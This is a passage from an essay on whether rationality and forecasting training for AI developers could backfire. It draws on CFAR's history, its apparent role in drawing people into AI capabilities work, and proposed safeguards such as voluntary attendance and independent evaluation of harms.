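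The deaths are therefore very weak evidence of what would happen to an engineer who took a forecasting course. They are a better reason for caution about intense communities that believe the world may soon end. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain quoted by SFist, says that cultish religions get people to ignore common sense about the present and focus on a fantastical future. Salamon's essay described something similar five years earlier. She has also said that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone is already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

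### Better excuses

A course can also give people better tools for defending what they already wanted to do. Experiments have not settled whether more skilled reasoners are more biased towards conclusions they like, but they provide little evidence that skill protects against this bias. Training may add to the problem by making a developer think she is objective.

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon describes her work as a maths tutor. After some months, she realised that she had been unconsciously prompting her students to act as if her explanations made sense, even when they didn't. Each time a student nodded, the lesson felt like a success, so she learned to get students to nod. She uses the story to explain how people can get steadily better at hiding bad news from themselves. A team that feels relieved whenever its system passes a safety test could gradually learn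 to write tests that the system passes.

Claiming to be rational can also make an organisation defensive about criticism. Salamon says she used to feel an urge to withhold information from CFAR's critics because she had claimed that it was run in the most rational way possible, which made any suggestion of a better way a threat. An AI company that presents itself as the most careful in its industry could face the same pressure when an employee finds a flaw in its safety work.

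The forecasting tournaments are the best evidence that training need not have this effect, since the trained volunteers became less overconfident. But they received scores they couldn't dispute, and CFAR's participants mostly did not. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon lists this lack of feedback as an unsolved problem. She admires how people at the Burning Man festival experiment with their identities while also repairing complicated electronics in a desert, because they can see at once from a broken circuit if their thinking has gone wrong. Commenters suggested data puzzles with known answers, and quizzes in which people state their confidence. Another commenter said he might work on such training again but wanted to master the basics first. He wrote that the community had hoped to be faster than science but often fell short of the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific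 field.

### Drawing people into building AI

People who warn about powerful AI also tell their audience that it is possible and important, and some listeners decide to build it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman's early ambition was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that in 2014 the idea was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him. With so few people taking AGI seriously, one persuasive writer could have made a large difference.

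Altman's statement does not prove that Yudkowsky's ideas led to OpenAI's founding. As the head of an AI company, Altman may have an interest in giving a fierce critic some of the credit. OpenAI's founders might have started it anyway, and others were making progress in AI at the time. Altman was also describing the influence of Yudkowsky's ideas rather than the effect of a course in calibration.

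The best direct evidence about training is a comment by one former participant on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. A workshop about ten years earlier had finally got them to act, and they began studying how to contribute to AI capabilities. They now think this was bad for the world and aren't sure that what they have done since makes up for it. They fear that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers. This is one case, but CFAR's clearest measured gain was in how people approached their projects, which would help someone trying to build AI as much as someone trying to make it safe.

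Salamon writes that a fair number of people who began at CFAR's workshops went into AI alignment work and gave the workshops part of the credit. Even a full list of where participants went would not show the training's effect, because some would have taken the same jobs without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 former participants work in AI, 60 on safety and 40 on making systems more capable. If 50 of the safety workers and 20 of the capabilities workers would have taken the same jobs anyway, the course moved 10 people into safety and 20 into capabilities, even though most of the 100 work on safety. A different guess about what people would have done could reverse the result.

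Counting people may also miss most of the effect, because one founder can matter more than a thousand engineers. Some jobs are hard to classify too. According to Ara's opinion column *Will AI lead us to extinction?*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not taking alignment seriously enough. A company started for that reason might develop safety methods that its rivals copy, give those rivals one more competitor to race against, or do both. To judge whether the overall effect is good or bad, someone would have to know how dangerous AI is and how much an extra year of preparation is worth. The sceptics and the worried could not settle those questions in months of discussion.

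### Safeguards

A company that trains its developers can avoid many of these harms without knowing how common they are. Attendance should be voluntary whenever a course asks people to examine their lives and values, and managers should not learn who declined. Otherwise an engineer may feel that her promotion depends on opening up to a stranger. The most complacent people may stay away, but the company could still require everyone to practise forecasting test results or making launch decisions using past cases, since this is ordinary professional training.

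Instructors should not also recruit, hire or assess participants. If an AI safety organisation pays for a course, an independent instructor can teach it, and the organisation can advertise its jobs afterwards to anyone who asks. Participants can then disagree, or leave less worried about AI risk than when they arrived, without losing anything.

Someone other than the instructors should evaluate the course, using tests that have right answers. The evaluator could also test whether students defer to people the community admires. One commenter on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* asks people whether they agree with a medical claim made by an admired writer. The writer has since admitted that the claim was a mistake. If people who took a course were more likely to accept such a claim than similar people who had not, the course would have taught them to trust admired writers instead of thinking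 for themselves.

The evaluators should also ask about harm, a month after the course and again a year later. They could ask whether participants are sleeping and seeing their friends, whether they made a major decision they regret, and whether anyone pressed them to do something they didn't want to do. The answers should be confidential, and the evaluators should try hardest to reach people who left early or stopped replying. They would need answers from 59 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 20. For a harm as rare as the two episodes among CFAR's 1,800 participants, they would need about 2,700, more than any single company is likely to train. For harms that rare, companies would have to pool their reports and warn people at risk before they sign up.
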